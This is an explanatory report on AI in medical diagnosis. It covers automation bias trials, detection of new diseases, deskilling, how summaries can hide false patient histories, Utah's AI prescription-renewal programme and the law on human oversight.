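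Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how training data ends up in a model's answers, but the dates suggest that at least some chatbots found the disease by searching the web. Clubic dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, while Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both are right, Copilot must have relied on the blog posts, which were probably only weeks old, and companies rarely train and release a model that quickly. This matters because a chatbot that searches the web could also check who published a claim and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

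Later answers were more cautious but inconsistent. Straight Arrow News reports that ChatGPT eventually described bixonimania as probably made up or a fringe condition, while Perplexity called it an emerging disease.

Accepting a false disease and missing a new one are opposite errors. Bixonimania existed only in written descriptions, so reading the papers would have exposed it. To catch a new disease that no one has described, a system has to recognise that patients' findings match nothing on record. A remedy for one error can make the other worse. A chatbot that ignored every condition reported by a single team would have rejected bixonimania, but it might also have rejected the 1981 report on five men in Los Angeles.

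### Could software notice a new disease across many patients?

Doctors recognised AIDS and COVID-19 by comparing patients, and software can compare far more patients than any doctor. But in December 2019, automated systems mainly passed on what people had already noticed. HealthMap, run from Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and other online reports for signs of outbreaks. It issued an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December, and the Canadian company BlueDot's software picked up the outbreak the next day. The alerts helped spread the news abroad, but Zhang Jixian had reported the illness three days before the first alert.

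Software that analysed hospital records might raise the alarm sooner. In the Chinese pilot study by Xiang and colleagues, doctors reported none of the 335 patients who met the official definition of pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals usually record the facts that the definition relies on, so software could apply the definition without waiting for a doctor's report.

Counting such patients would still not be enough. The pilot's figures average about 13 patients per hospital per week. If seven patients with a new disease arrived in one week, about as many as Zhang's hospital had by 29 December, the count would be about 20. Even with no new disease, a hospital that averages 13 would have 20 or more in about 4% of weeks, assuming that patients fall ill independently. A system that monitored 1,000 such hospitals and raised an alarm at 20 would produce about 43 false alarms a week.

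A more specific pattern would be easier to detect. Suppose software could pick out patients whose lung scans looked like the ones that worried Zhang, and a hospital normally had one such patient a week. The seven new patients would raise the count to eight, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one week in 100,000. Across 1,000 hospitals, that would mean about one false alarm every two years.

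But nobody would have known in advance to count that pattern. If the software tracked 10,000 equally rare patterns, it would again raise about 100 false alarms a week. Someone would have to investigate each one, or the software would need further evidence, such as the same pattern at a second hospital.

Tang and colleagues intend the software to group similar patients. They point out that hospitals often use different names for an emerging disease, and that doctors need groups of similar cases to examine, not a separate prediction for each patient. Experts would then decide whether to name a group, split it or merge it with another. The software put only about half of the images from new classes in the right group, so the experts would have a lot to correct. It could also group patients because they were scanned on the same machine.

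Hospital records may also lack the information that connects the patients, as most records in the Chinese pilot did. In Wuhan, software could have found that several people had similar pneumonia, but it couldn't have linked them to the Huanan market if nobody had asked where they worked.

### How to build a fair test

Griot and colleagues recommend testing models on medical knowledge published after their training ended. Researchers would need to test a system on real patients as well as exam questions to find out whether it can notice a new disease.

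To test whether a model can tell that a case lies outside what it knows, researchers would choose a disease that doctors first described after the model's training data ended, and switch off the model's web access. They would use each patient's record as it stood at the first visit, without any diagnosis or comment added later. They would mix these patients, in realistic proportions, with others who had similar complaints but known diseases, both common and rare. Without those other patients, a system that flagged everyone would get a perfect score. The model would have to be allowed to answer that no known disease fits, and its developers would have to fix any confidence threshold before they saw the test cases.

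Because the new disease had no name for the model to give, the researchers would score the model on three other things: how many patients with the disease it flagged, how many other patients it flagged, and whether it recommended a useful next step, such as isolating the patient or sequencing a sample. A second part of the test would present the patients in order of arrival and record how many it took before the model connected their cases.

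Comparing the system with doctors is harder, because doctors who take the test will probably have heard of the disease. Researchers could train a model only on text written before December 2019, give it the records of the first COVID-19 patients, and compare its answers with what doctors wrote before they knew what the disease was.

Researchers can test a classifier by removing a known disease from its training data and seeing whether it flags patients who have that disease, as Tang and colleagues did by hiding labels. This is much harder with an LLM, because its training text mentions most diseases in thousands of places, including pages that describe the symptoms without naming the disease.

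## Which parts of diagnosis still need a person, and does human review work?

Doctors who review an AI's answers catch some of its mistakes, but they also accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Review works better when the reviewer can look at the evidence directly. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary usually can't tell that the patient's history was false. Some parts of diagnosis still need a person because software can't examine the patient, because current systems do them badly, or because someone has to be accountable for the result.

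### GPT-4 alone, and doctors using GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The physicians earned points for their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. Brodeur and colleagues later gave o1-preview six cases from this trial and compared its performance with the trial's results. They did the same with five cases from another trial, which asked about treatment and other next steps in care.

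| | Median score, diagnosis cases | Median score, care cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians using GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% | 34% |

In the diagnosis cases, physicians who had GPT-4 did hardly better than those who didn't, and much worse than GPT-4 alone. They must have either failed to get good answers from it or failed to use them. But in the care cases, GPT-4 and the physicians using it scored almost the same.

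This result doesn't show that a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis will make it worse. The physicians could question GPT-4 however they liked, but nobody gave them a finished answer to check. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompts, whereas some physicians may have lacked practice with it. The scoring also rewards writing out all the reasoning, which LLMs do readily. The study used only six cases, so the size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain. Goh and colleagues put it at 16 percentage points over physicians using the usual sources, with a plausible range of 2 to 30.

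Later trials of doctors using AI have had more encouraging results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion. But the doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. So there is good evidence that AI can improve doctors' answers to written cases, but much less evidence that doctors improve the AI's answers. Written cases also don't let doctors question the patient or discover that a fact is wrong.

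### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

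| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the others may have avoided the errors because they didn't see the flawed advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

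*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists had much less trouble with wrong AI predictions. They diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist adopted it and made the diagnosis worse. The pathologists could check the prediction against the tissue images, while the physicians in Pakistan had only a written case, which may explain part of the difference. The two trials also differed in specialty and in how often the AI was wrong.

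Physicians are more likely to follow an LLM's advice when it cites sources, whether or not the advice is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM's help. When a physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician adopted the LLM's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, citations reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

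Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the LLM is right when it and the physician disagree. Suppose exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the LLM is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, physicians would end up with about 46 correct answers without supporting citations and 69 with them. If the LLM is right in only 40, they would end up with about 69 without citations and 52 with them. Citations increase the number of correct answers only when the LLM is right in more than about 57% of disagreements.

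It also matters when reviewers see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an LLM's explanation when they saw it before forming their own opinion. A reviewer who writes down a diagnosis first has something to compare the AI's answer with.

Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three. Half also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on tests and a coloured rating of each recommendation, generated by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. This safeguard works only if the other LLMs detect the error. If they are all given the same false history, they may all rate the same wrong diagnosis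 as sound.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from working clinics shows that clinicians also ignore much good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024. Most staff were clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors but can diagnose and prescribe. They could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o for advice.

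A panel of physicians judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians at least partly adopted this advice in 67 of these visits (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

The contrast between 58% and 22% probably overstates automation bias. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases and found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the AI had omitted something or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept the mistake would count as having followed harmful advice, even if the AI had made no difference. The researchers found no patients harmed as a result.

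The same group then ran a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. This time the AI automatically checked the clinicians' notes and displayed a red alert if something seemed wrong or dangerous.

Experts examined 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Having the final say let clinicians reject bad advice, but they also used it to reject a lot of good advice.

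Notes written with the AI's help were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate slightly favoured the AI. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or a rare harm.

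### Do doctors lose skill when they rely on AI?

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after they began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during some colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

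The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other changes in the patients or the season could still explain some of it. If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention because they had got used to the AI's markers, since three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

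A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
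| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but the two studies used different AI systems and different measures. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies without the AI afterwards, too few to judge them individually.

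Both studies concern spotting growths on a screen, so they don't show whether doctors who let an AI take the history become worse at questioning patients or noticing contradictions.

### Why a summary can hide a false history

Suppose the man with chest pain tells an AI that he takes no medicines. Later he mentions "a tablet for my blood", then says he stopped it. The AI summarises this as "no regular medicines". A doctor would have to read the whole conversation, not just the summary, to see a reason to check with the pharmacy.

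Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a doctor loses when the summary of a patient's conversation leaves out contradictions. Suppose one patient in ten gives a false answer about medicines, and that contradictions appear in 30% of conversations with those patients and 3% of conversations with the others (invented figures). A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the probability of a false answer from 10% to about 53%. A summary without contradictions reads the same whether or not the answer was false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however carefully the doctor reads it.

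Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, those observations can't show which is true. A reviewer in that position needs new evidence, because more skill or time won't help.

Summaries can also add errors. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy". They cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 47% of the summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42% contained invented information, although the potential for harm was low on average. If the AI never asked about medicines, the summary may not show this, and any advice that depends on the answer is unsupported.

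Giving the reviewer the full conversation solves only part of the problem, because a patient who lies consistently won't contradict themselves in it. To catch that lie, the reviewer needs evidence from another source or the chance to question the patient again.

### Why six tasks still need a person

The need for a person has different causes in different parts of diagnosis, and better models would remove only some of them.

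| Task | Missing senses or access | Present performance | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the patient | Main reason | | |
| Obtaining outside accounts | Main reason | | Part of the reason |
| Deciding to doubt someone | | Main reason | Main reason |
| Deciding that a case is new and reporting it | Part of the reason | Main reason | Part of the reason |
| Acting under uncertainty | | Part of the reason | Main reason |
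| Answering for the result | | | Main reason |

**Examining the patient.** A chatbot couldn't have heard the murmur of the man with the torn aorta. An examination doesn't always require a doctor. A nurse could record the heart sounds with a digital stethoscope for software to analyse. But someone has to be with the patient, and a more capable LLM wouldn't change that.

**Obtaining outside accounts.** Software can search a pharmacy database if the hospital connects it, and could probably phone a relative. The obstacle is mostly permission. Someone must find out whether the patient agrees to the call and judge whether it is safe. A woman whose partner broke her wrist could be in danger if a program called him to check her story.

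**Deciding to doubt someone.** Neither people nor software can reliably recognise a lie from the way someone talks. Software can point out that a record contradicts the patient, but a person should ask the patient about it, because a mistaken accusation can leave an ill person without treatment. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an institution that relies on a claim about someone should have to support it, and should give that person a real chance to challenge it. On that view, a hospital shouldn't refuse pain relief just because a program gave the patient a high suspicion score.

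**Deciding that a case is new and reporting it.** Current models are unreliable at this, since even GPT-5.5 often failed to notice that an exam question had no correct option. The Chinese pilot study of unexplained pneumonia showed that doctors are not dependable either. Software could report new cases automatically, but deciding to isolate patients or close a market requires legal authority and an investigation outside the hospital.

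**Acting under uncertainty.** Doctors often have to treat a patient before they know the diagnosis. If treatment does *B* units of good when the patient has the disease and *H* units of harm when they don't, it is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). That threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if they are equal. Software can do this calculation, and may estimate the probability better than a doctor. But *B* and *H* depend partly on what the patient cares about. For example, patients differ in whether they would accept a risky operation for a small chance of a cure. An AI could ask about this, so the case for involving a person rests more on the patient's right to have someone responsible explain the choice than on anything the AI can't do.

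A person still has to answer for a diagnosis. A court can order a company to pay damages, and a licensing board can suspend a doctor, but neither can penalize a model in a comparable way. The person who answers for a decision must also have had a fair chance to change it. A doctor who has to approve a hundred summaries an hour without access to the patients could take the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have found.

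### Should an AI ever act without a doctor?

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI system made by Doctronic that is allowed to renew existing prescriptions. Renewal involves the diagnostic question of whether something has changed that makes the drug unsafe, though it is not the same as making a diagnosis.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how the system confirms the patient's identity and location, then asks about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds a problem, it refers the patient to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs and changes to treatment.

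The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wants a clinician to decide every case. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, it called for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to defend physician oversight. The best argument for this position is that patients often don't know what to report. A man who has become breathless may put it down to age and answer "no" to a program's question about side effects, in which case no referral rule can catch the problem. A doctor who sees him climb onto the examination couch may realise that something is wrong.

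That argument supports having a doctor see the patient, not just sign the prescription. A doctor who approves a renewal from a list without speaking to the patient has no more information than the program, and perhaps less.

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argue for letting an AI act alone within set limits. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they say the fair comparison is with patients who go without medicine because they can't get a renewal in time. Their case is stronger because the system handles drugs that a clinician has already chosen and passes anything unusual to a person. A wrongly renewed drug can still do harm, but so can a gap in treatment for epilepsy or high blood pressure. The founders also cite 125,000 deaths a year among people who don't take their medicines as prescribed.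 That figure is a poor measure of what faster renewals could achieve, because many people miss doses for other reasons, such as cost or side effects.

The patient's account is the weak point, because checking identity and prescriptions confirms who the patient is and what a doctor once prescribed, but not whether the patient takes the drug or feels well on it. About a fifth of the people Levy and colleagues surveyed had at some time hidden from a clinician that they weren't taking a medicine as instructed. A patient who wants a quick renewal has another reason to say all is well.

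The founders' test of what works best in practice could also justify a more radical position, that human involvement should shrink wherever it lowers accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *k* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then:

accuracy after review = *a* − *as* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*k* is greater than *as*, where *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *k* is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils less than about 4% of its right answers. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit is 0.8%. As an AI improves, it becomes harder for the same reviewer to improve on its answers. On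 this view, requiring a doctor's approval could lead to deaths, as a careless machine could, and the results for GPT-4 alone suggest that review may already lower accuracy on some written cases.

But *a* has to be measured on the patients the AI will actually serve. Most tests of AI working alone used cases that clinicians had prepared, with facts that the researchers took to be true. In a clinic, false histories and missing examinations would cause additional errors. A doctor with access to the patient is best placed to correct those errors, so *k* could also be much higher there. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes five correct diagnoses of a minor rash and catches one torn aorta lowers accuracy but does more good than harm.

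The case for removing the human reviewer is weakest when the AI has only the patient's own account, and most convincing when the AI and the doctor see the same complete evidence, as with a scan, and someone has measured how well each performs.

### Three ways to organise oversight

A doctor can watch the AI at work, approve its decisions later or see only the cases it refers.

**Live supervision** gives the doctor the most information. A supervisor who watches the whole conversation, as in the AMIE clinic study, sees contradictions as they appear and can ask about them while the patient is still there. Watching takes a lot of a doctor's time, so it suits early testing better than routine use. A supervisor who watches hundreds of conversations without incident may also get bored and stop paying attention.

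**Later sign-off** takes less time, but for it to be useful, the doctor needs the full conversation and the relevant records as well as the summary, and a way to contact the patient before treatment starts. Research on automation bias also suggests asking the doctor for a diagnosis before showing the AI's. To find out whether reviewers are checking, a hospital could occasionally insert a test case with a known error and count how many notice it.

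Utah requires physician sign-off only for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error in one renewal in 500, the physician would have about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Even a perfect record over 250 renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. If the physician sees only the patient's answers, a renewal based on a false answer will look correct.

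**Referral triggers** send only some cases to a doctor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients give a history with a serious error, and software refers anyone whose account conflicts with a pharmacy or hospital record. If it refers 30 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950, the doctor sees 125 patients, about one in four of whom gave a history with a serious error. If the doctor instead checked 125 patients at random, they would expect to find about six. However, the software doesn't refer the other 20 patients whose histories contain serious errors, so the doctor never sees them.

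An AI can be confident in a wrong diagnosis, so it matters what triggers human review. Low confidence is one reason to refer a patient, but others don't depend on the AI's own estimate: a conflict between two sources, an essential question that the patient can't answer, a finding that none of the suggested diagnoses explains, or a treatment that hasn't worked. A hospital can also refer some of the remaining patients at random to find out what these triggers miss.

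### What the law requires

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

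The law therefore relies on a professional being able to check the advice. In the trials of wrong advice, many professionals who could have found an error did not. If a recommendation is based on a patient's false answer, a professional can review that stated basis and still find nothing wrong.

US states regulate who may practise medicine. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waived some of the state's rules for Doctronic, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). A critic told KUER that the system also counts as a medical device under federal law, but that the FDA has signalled a hands-off approach to AI, so neither the state nor the federal government is applying its normal checks. State officials answered the licensing board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the programme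 going, but reserved the power to change or cancel it. Medical Economics (2026) reported that it was still running in late May.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Awareness alone does not prevent automation bias, since the physicians in Pakistan still showed it after 20 hours of training.

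The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
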